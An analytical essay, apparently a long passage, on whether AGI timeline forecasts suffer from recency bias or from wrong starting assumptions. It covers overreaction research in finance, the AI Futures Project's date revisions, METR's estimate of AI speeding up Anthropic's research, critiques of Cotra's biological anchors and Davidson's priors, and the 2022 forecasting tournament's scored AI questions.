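Economists have studied overreaction to recent events mostly in financial forecasts, because investors state their expectations regularly and the results soon follow. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six data sets on investors' expectations of the stock market, including Gallup polls, a survey of company finance chiefs and investment newsletters. Together, the data covered 1963 to 2011. All six showed much the same pattern. Investors expected high returns after the market had risen, but returns tended to be lower after expectations were high.

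In *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2018), Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed a mechanism. When news makes some outcome more likely than before, that outcome comes easily to mind, and people overestimate its probability. In the simplest version of their theory,

stated forecast = sound forecast + θ × (sound forecast now − sound forecast before the news)

If θ is zero, people react correctly. The three economists estimated a value of about 0.9 from professional forecasts of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, which means that forecasters react almost twice as strongly as they should. They still react in the right direction, because in the theory people exaggerate real news rather than invent it.

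*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), by the same authors and Rafael La Porta, found this pattern among stock analysts. The paper sorted US shares from 1981 to 2015 by analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth. The tenth of shares with the highest forecasts returned about 3% on average over the next year, compared with about 15% for the tenth with the lowest. Companies that had grown quickly were more likely to become exceptional successes, but such successes were much rarer than the forecasts implied.

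If AI forecasters overreact to the same degree, evidence that justifies moving a date from 2030 to 2029 would lead them to say early 2028. However, nobody has measured θ for AI forecasts, and the financial value may be a poor guide. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict the next values of a randomly generated series. Participants overreacted most when changes in the series soon faded and hardly at all when changes were permanent. AI models don't lose abilities the way a share price loses its gains, so forecasters are less likely to overreact when judging the level AI has reached. They are more likely to overreact when estimating the growth rate, which determines a trend-based date, because an unusually fast few months may well be followed by slower ones.

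Other experiments found the opposite error. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was common for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

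Trend-based forecasters plot logarithms, which largely keeps them from underestimating exponential growth. People who answer surveys by intuition are more likely to make this error. One expert panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2030, about three years later than METR's trend implied. The panel may have underestimated exponential growth, or its members may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

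The psychological research suggests that people exaggerate changes in a growth rate and underestimate where steady growth leads, so it doesn't predict that recent progress makes everybody's timelines too short. In a formal model, an impressive new AI model can easily influence the forecaster's judgement of how capable an automated coder must be, but it has less influence on the slope, because a computer fits that.

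### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes the reasons for its dates, so its revisions are useful for checking whether it overreacts to recent data. The revisions began before *AI 2027* was published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the summer of 2024. The team left the scenario in 2027, partly because changing the story would have been annoying.

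| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates in December 2025 came mainly from corrections to the model, so it is weak evidence of how the group reacts to news. The move back to earlier dates in April 2026 is better evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons for it: METR's new test suite, the results of newly evaluated models, a shorter doubling time, and a lower requirement for the automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the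 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to one of three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings. Those take 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one, so the faster pace saves 18 months. Reducing the requirement to one year of work removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months. The full model gave a smaller total saving, about 18 months, partly because its later doublings are faster anyway.

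Kokotajlo based the shorter doubling time on several models and a revised test suite, but he based the lower requirement on only one model, Opus 4.6. The lower requirement is therefore the part of the update most likely to reflect recency bias. It may also count the same evidence twice, because Opus 4.6's long time horizon had already brought the forecast forward by raising the starting point and steepening the trend. The model's performance is a reason to lower the requirement as well only if it was more useful in real work than its time horizon suggested. That is possible, since coding agents had become much more popular that winter. Anthropic's Claude Code reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

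Kokotajlo and colleagues also considered the views of researchers at AI companies who still said that automated research was coming even sooner. They gave these views little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

The August revision moved Kokotajlo's median about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter. They judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from roughly 65% in April.

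In November they made a much larger change. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues report that even Kokotajlo, who usually expects the earliest dates, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%.

### What METR published about Anthropic

METR based its assessment, the main cause of the November change, on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, headcount and the use of AI. thezvi quotes METR as saying that the full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions.

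The public version contains METR's conclusions and one detailed measurement. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

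Much of the evidence for a faster trend comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in the growth rate more likely, but outsiders can't test them.

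The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of analysis give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got a speed-up of 1.4 times. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

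The 1.9 is a ratio, so it will be too high if the earlier growth rate was unusually low. METR raised this possibility for 2023 to 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's normal pace had been 25% faster than the one METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. But the estimate would soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

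In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates of their own speed. Those who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But he said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

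### Whether the November revision was too large

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
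| Extend the speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods depend heavily on what happened at one company in the past year, so they could share the same error even though their results look consistent.

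The last method in the table shows the effect of relying on the newest observation. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. This gave the earliest date of all. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later, because this ruled out some of the simulations in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

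Their earlier forecasts also gave them a reason to doubt the new figure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. At 4%, the odds against it were 24 to 1, so METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it was smaller, just to make the two equally probable. The evidence is probably not that strong, because METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. Someone who fully trusted the August model should have concluded that METR's figure was probably too high, and revised the date much less than they did.

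Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model was probably wrong. This is reasonable if they already doubted it, because then their real odds were never as long as 24 to 1. They considered several explanations for the mistake, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Until they know what was wrong, it is hard to say how much of the model's output they should still use, and filtering its simulations relies on a great deal of that output.

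Financial research gives another rough check. If Lifland had overreacted as strongly as the forecasters of credit spreads, only about 1.6 years of his three-year revision would have been justified. His median should then have been 2028 or 2029, so even a bias that large would make his date only one or two years too early.

The group may also have reacted too slowly before November. thezvi notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and an estimate of about 1.7-fold in its documentation for a Haiku model. Both estimates included speed-ups from causes other than AI. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecasts the AI Futures Project follows, had expected only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year. thezvi argues that anyone who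 made a major revision because of METR's report had probably made a mistake beforehand. The AI Futures Project also updates its forecasts every few months, so evidence that accumulated gradually can change its dates in a single jump.

### When recent data deserve more weight

Trend-based forecasters can reply that recent data should count for more if the growth rate has really changed. Including earlier years would make the estimated slope more stable, but it would partly reflect a rate that no longer applies.

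A standard model for tracking a moving quantity shows how much more. Suppose the true growth rate drifts from one period to the next by random amounts with variance q, and each measurement of it has an error with variance r. Once the forecaster has a long series, the best weight K to put on each new measurement satisfies

K² / (1 − K) = q / r

The rest of the weight, 1 − K, goes to the previous estimate. If the drift in the true rate has the same variance as the measurement errors, K is 0.62, and the newest measurement should get more weight than all the earlier ones combined. If the variance of the drift is only a hundredth of that of the errors, K is about 0.1. Recency bias means using a larger K than these variances justify, so nobody can identify it from the weights alone. Critics and defenders of trend-based forecasts therefore have to argue about how often the pace of AI progress changes.

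There is good evidence of a change since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several types of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. A curve that follows chance bumps in the data does badly on this test. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. METR's early suggestion of a three-to-five-month doubling time also held up, though it was based on only six models. With more data, METR's January figures were 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024.

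The faster growth since October 2025 has less support. Fewer models show it, the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and most of the evidence is confidential. A forecaster could therefore use the post-2024 trend with some confidence and still adjust only partway toward METR's new estimate.

The AI Futures Project can also point out that it has revised its dates both ways, as it did in the subtitle of its April update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later, because they should already have made any revision they can predict. Reversals are consistent with this, but overreaction also produces them, since a forecaster who moves too far after good news will have to move back when the excitement fades. Kokotajlo's path from 2028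 to late 2029 and back to 2027 fits either account, especially since the step to later dates came mostly from fixing errors.

Forecasts on Metaculus moved much further, and mostly in one direction. According to 80,000 Hours, the site's median for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020. Epoch AI's 2023 review put it at 2039, and by the end of 2024 it was 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. The median date moved almost forty years earlier in less than five years. Overreaction to each new model doesn't explain this well, because it should have caused larger reversals. A long run of revisions in the same direction is more typical of forecasters who react too little to each piece of evidence. Economists have found both patterns in professional forecasts of the economy. Individuals tend to overreact to news, while the average of their forecasts adjusts too slowly because each person has seen only part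 of the evidence. The forecasters on Metaculus may also have started from dates that were much too late.

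## The second explanation: requirements forecasts started from wrong assumptions

A forecaster who starts with dates that are far too late can take years to correct them, even while responding sensibly to every new result. A requirements-based forecast can start with the wrong central estimate, range of uncertainty or growth rates.

A forecaster's probability distribution for the required computation can be centred far from the true value, such as at 10³⁵ FLOP when 10³⁰ would be enough. It can also be too narrow, giving the true value almost no probability. Even a forecaster who knows the requirement exactly can miss the date by decades by assuming growth rates that are too low and so expecting companies to reach it too late. Treating those rates as single known numbers also makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

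So far, forecasters can check only the growth rates. Nobody will know how much effective compute the system requires until somebody builds it. Until then, forecasters know only that, with the methods companies have tried, it requires more than they have already used.

### Cotra's growth rates and the measured ones

In 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten checked the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed. He used Epoch AI's data, as collected by John Crox for *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model. Alexander found that both had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall, but had ignored the growing length of training runs. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI measured a gain of about 200%, which means efficiency roughly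 tripled each year.

The table gives yearly multiples. The assumed figures for physical computation come from dividing the growth in effective compute by the gain from algorithms.

| | Assumed, in Alexander's comparison | Measured | Assumed, in Crox's comparison | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |

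On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall by Alexander's figures but only about half by Crox's, where physical computation accounts for the rest.

The two comparisons probably differ because they cover different years. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double only every two years. Her forecast for physical computation was therefore fairly good up to 2025, but after that it has computation growing only 1.9-fold a year, about half the measured pace. The settings Crox lists for Davidson's model are close to this slower rate.

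The effect on dates is clearest in the earlier example, where the largest project had 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2025, seven and a half orders of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon requirement.

| Growth after 2025 | Effective compute, yearly multiple | Requirement affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 2.5 | 2044 |
| Measured growth in physical computation only | 4.8 | 2036 |
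| Measured gain from algorithms only | 5.6 | 2035 |
| Both | 10.7 | 2032 |

Alexander says that correcting only Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. The example supports him, but correcting only her assumption about physical computation brings the forecast almost as close.

Cotra also capped the total gain from better algorithms, at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach that cap in a little over six years, by about 2026. Correcting the rate of improvement therefore means changing the cap too, and the last two dates in the table assume that progress continues past it.

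### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was the image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, who took networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. They found that the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, which means it had halved about every 16 months. She also cited software for a standard set of optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. An older study of six fields of computing suggested halving times of anywhere from 13 to 36 months.

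Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two or three years for most anchors and to three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She doubted that researchers could improve a transformative model directly before anyone had trained one, and she thought that halving its total requirement might take separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was a great deal of room for judgement and expected many readers to choose other numbers.

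Cotra's adjustment accounts for less of the error than the study's own figure does. Halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3, which accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 1.3 and the measured 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the date in the example would have moved only from 2044 to 2040. Even the fastest rate in her sources is only 1.9-fold a year.

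Progress in matching AlexNet's performance turned out to be a poor guide to progress on the most advanced models. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found most of the big efficiency gains on easy tasks, while the hardest tasks still have a lot of room for improvement.

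*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests another reason: some inventions save more computation the larger the model is. The paper compares Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy takes little computation by current standards, so a study of the computation needed to reach it would miss most of this kind of gain.

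If the advantage keeps growing at that pace, it rises about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in computation. A company that increases its training computation 4.1-fold a year, the long-run trend the paper uses, would then become 1.8 times as efficient each year without inventing anything. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

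A forecast that multiplies computation by algorithmic progress as if the two were independent would therefore underestimate how much a slowdown in spending would delay AGI. If companies increased computation only twofold a year, the automatic gain would also fall, from 1.8-fold to about 1.3-fold. However, this evidence comes from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the results to 10²³.

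### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers still disagree widely about the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, cites published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and some estimates fall below that range.

Many estimates fall near the bottom of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), finds that the price of reaching a given test score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms. That figure is for the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation needed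 to reach equal performance falls two- to sixfold a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation that any model had used so far to reach each of a series of scores on a broad index of AI ability. That amount fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. But this measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing ability. They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a shortcut that isn't available to whoever gets there first. In one early case, training the small model this way took only 3% of the computation used to train the original.

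At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed, which isn't far above Cotra's 1.3. On this narrow definition, Cotra's main error was leaving out better data, which also reduces the computation a company needs.

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate covers all training, including the later stages that produce reasoning models. Most estimates capture those stages poorly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that they add another threefold a year.

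| Estimate | Yearly gain | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 2035 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 | 2030 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 | 2028 |

These dates assume the same starting point and the measured growth in physical computation of 3.6-fold a year. The estimates of yearly gains differ by a factor of almost 40, but the dates differ by only seven years, and all are well before 2044. If physical computation keeps growing at this pace, Cotra's combined growth rate was too low whichever estimate is right.

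Ho explains that the estimates are so uncertain because companies rarely say how much computation they used and most tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers have to draw trend lines through a handful of models. Some of those lines imply implausible gains of 30,000-fold a year. In one of his own papers, Ho assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. A critic showed that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimated how much ability rises each year at a fixed amount of computation, and its estimates varied sixteenfold.

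An efficiency gain of tenfold a year also seems implausible at first. It would make DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, a million times as efficient as GPT-2 from six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and inventions that work best at large scale explain much of the gain, but he isn't sure they add up to a factor of a million.

### What six years without AGI should do to a forecast

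If the only news is that companies have used more computation and still don't have AGI, a forecast should move later. Forecasters have moved their dates much earlier since 2020, so correcting a prior as time passed doesn't seem to explain the change by itself.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 16 orders of magnitude, starting from today's effective compute. The median requirement is then 8 orders of magnitude away. Companies will reach it in 14 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and in 8 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

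Now suppose companies cross the first 6 orders without success. The requirement must lie in the remaining 10, so the median is now 5 orders beyond the new position, or 11 from the original one, which is 3 higher than before. In general, crossing x orders without success raises the median by x/2.

If growth is 3.6-fold a year, companies take almost 11 years to cross those 6 orders of magnitude and another 9 to reach the median, so the forecast moves from year 14 to year 20. If growth turns out to be 10.7-fold, they cross the 6 orders in about 6 years and reach the median 5 years later, in year 11. In that case, faster growth moves the forecast earlier by more than the failure moves it later. But a forecaster who expects growth to drop back to 3.6-fold after the first 6 orders should forecast year 15, close to the original year 14.

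The probability of success in the next order of magnitude also rises, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 10, because fewer orders of magnitude remain in which the requirement could lie. Someone who reasons this way can become more worried about the next few years even as their median estimate of the requirement rises.

The example is close to what has happened, since growth of 10.7-fold a year covers about 6 orders of magnitude in 6 years. Cotra's forecast would have moved less because she gave the low requirements little weight. On the figures used here, companies have now reached about the level of effective compute she expected for 2030, and she gave only an 8% chance of success by then. Ruling out that 8% moves her median to what used to be the 54th percentile, which is a few years later at her original growth rates.

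Unless growth is faster, a forecaster needs positive evidence to justify an earlier date. Suppose that after the 6 orders, AI can do hours of programming work unaided, and the forecaster thinks this three times as likely if the requirement lies in the nearer half of the remaining range than in the farther half. The nearer half then has a probability of 75%, and the median is 3.3 orders away instead of 5. At 10.7-fold growth, that brings the date forward by about a year and a half. Whether the factor should be three or closer to one depends on how strongly AI's recent successes indicate that the requirement is near, which is also at issue in the dispute about recency bias.

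### Forecasts that ignore what AI can do

Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which Open Philanthropy published in 2021, leave out almost all evidence of this kind. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned only two things each year: how much research people had done and whether anyone had built AGI. He then asked what that person should believe in 2021.

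The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, the chance in the next year is 1 in 66, which implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. Davidson replaced it with a more general formula:

chance in the next trial = 1 / (N + n / v)

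Here 1/N is the chance of success the forecaster gave the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v measures how firmly the forecaster holds the original belief. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Davidson kept v at 1 and chose an N of 300, mostly by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals in science and technology. He listed 11 that researchers had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. An N of 300 gives AI research a 25% chance of success in its first century, which he considered a conservative reading of that record. He called all such comparisons weak and thought any N from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable.

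With these values, the chance in the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is 4%. The chance by 2036 rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in computation, because both have been growing fast. Davidson combined the three versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

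Most of the pessimism comes from the choice of N, because sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. By the end of 2026, the calendar version would give 1 in 370, whether or not AI had progressed since GPT-3. Davidson listed this as a weakness, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high because AI was still so far from AGI. Anyone who uses the formula today leaves out a great deal of evidence for higher probabilities.

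The assumption of a constant chance per trial drew the most criticism. In the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader called it obvious nonsense, because attempts at an invention have almost no chance of success until the necessary knowledge and materials exist. Another replied that Edison found his light bulb filament by trying thousands of materials, each with much the same chance of working. The critic answered that this was true only of the last stage, because inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying, and others had patented one about 40 years before Edison.

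Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance starts much lower, but after a few decades it comes within a factor of two of the simple version's, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. This is a good defence of the simple version for a forecaster who really has been in isolation, but one who can see which steps researchers have completed has no reason to use it.

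The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), complained that readers have to dig for key assumptions when a paper scatters them. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* thought the prior should be earlier because interest in the subject grows as AGI approaches. If the number of interested people grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks when AGI will arrive will ask within one doubling time of its arrival. But people who used this argument in any earlier boom would have been wrong, so it adds little.

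When Epoch AI's staff rated how much they trusted five explicit models in 2023, they still gave Davidson's forecast a weight of 28%, and Cotra's 50%. Averaged with those weights, the five models had a median of 2089, 37 years later than Cotra's alone. Much of the delay came from outside-view models that allow for AGI taking centuries, as might happen if it needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen.

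### The 2026 argument over biological anchors

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but that one bad estimate ruined the result. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and progress was smooth enough to measure. He also defends her requirement. He now thinks very short and very long training horizons are unlikely, but they roughly cancel out, and keeping only the middle one barely changes the forecast.

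He rules out the short horizon because METR has found that AI can already do tasks lasting hours, but he confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's, which concerns training data. Models trained largely to predict the next word can now do hours of work, which is some evidence for the short horizon. The evidence is mixed, because companies also train models by trial and error on long tasks. If the short horizon is right, the centre of Cotra's forecast was too high as well, and at the measured growth rate the example project could meet the requirement by 2029 instead of 2032.

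Some of Alexander's critics on the forum LessWrong think the method could never have worked. Rough estimates work when each input is approximately known. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. In their view, the biological comparisons were unrelated to the real requirement, so averaging several of them could not produce a useful estimate of it.

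Errors in growth rates compound. If progress is actually threefold a year, a forecast that assumes 1.3-fold will be off by a factor of more than 4,000 after ten years. Cotra's worst mistake was therefore in the growth rate, which researchers can measure, and it would have made the forecast wrong even if the requirement estimated from biology had been exactly right.

The critics also disagree with Alexander about whether the paradigm change Yudkowsky predicted has happened. They point to reasoning models such as GPT-5, which probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander replies that the change was too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A defender of Cotra's model can also count the change as algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI's tenfold estimate does. But if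 algorithmic progress can include improvements from any cause, Cotra's model becomes very hard to prove wrong.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers would probably find a better method first. AGI would therefore arrive before Cotra's date whether deep learning worked quickly or slowly. This argument can be made without estimating the requirement, but it doesn't give a date.

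Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident. According to Astral Codex Ten, he objected that she had used fixed values instead of distributions for rates such as algorithmic progress. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, though he had two more years of data.

His objection mostly affects the probability of early dates. Suppose the requirement is exactly 8 orders of magnitude away. If growth is fixed at 3.6-fold a year, AGI arrives in 14 years, with no chance of arriving sooner. If growth is equally likely to be twofold, 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold, AGI takes 27, 14 or 8 years. The median is still 14 years, but there is a one-in-three chance of AGI within 8. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. A wider range of growth rates would have raised that figure even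 if she had kept her best guesses.

The blogger nostalgebraist noticed at the time that Cotra's forecast depended heavily on a few inputs. He argued that her elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that the price of computation would keep falling. He also mentioned in passing that she had based her figure for algorithmic progress on very little research. Alexander thinks his main argument was wrong, though he was right about the thin research.

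Some readers suspect, less charitably, that Cotra started from her conclusion, and that if she had used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. They attribute this to the motivated reasoning that most people are prone to, not to dishonesty. As evidence, they cite her 2022 revision, which moved the median ten years earlier. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events, so in 2020 someone who judged the inputs differently could already have arrived at an earlier date.

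Alexander looked into this and came to doubt it, because Cotra had found only one directly relevant study of algorithmic progress and had little freedom in choosing a rate. Removing her adjustment changes the date in the example by only four years, which supports him on that input. She had far more freedom in choosing the requirement, and social pressure on that choice would be hard to detect.

The best defence of the method is that correcting its growth rates gives dates close to current forecasts, as Crox also found when he recalculated Davidson's model. But a model with many uncertain inputs can produce almost any date, so people who already know which date they want can choose a correction that gives it. This is unlikely to have happened with the growth rates, because Epoch AI measured them for general use. It is a greater risk with Crox's lower requirement, which depends on his own estimate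 of how much research AI could automate in 2024.

A correction made in advance would be more convincing, and Kokotajlo says he made one. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the result. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Karnofsky also drew on Cotra's report but arrived at 2060, so one early success among several users is weak evidence for the method. Kokotajlo's forecast also counts as a success only by comparison with current forecasts, which could be wrong.

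## What past forecasts show about each explanation

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050, but forecasters have predicted test scores, time horizons and revenue for dates that have passed. If recency bias is the main problem, people who rely heavily on recent data should usually have overestimated these results. Forecasters should have underestimated them if they started from growth rates that were too low. These forecasts test only the assumed pace of progress, not the training requirement or the threshold.

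### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics). They made their final forecasts by the end of October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

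| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. The four mistakes were related, because the same general improvement in language models raised all four results, and anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong each time.

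The same participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

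Some XPT forecasters had considered recency bias. Hadshar (2023) summarises the teams' written arguments in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Participants who expected advanced AI soon pointed to impressive recent progress, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view. On the AI tests scored so far, the recent past predicted results better than the longer view did.

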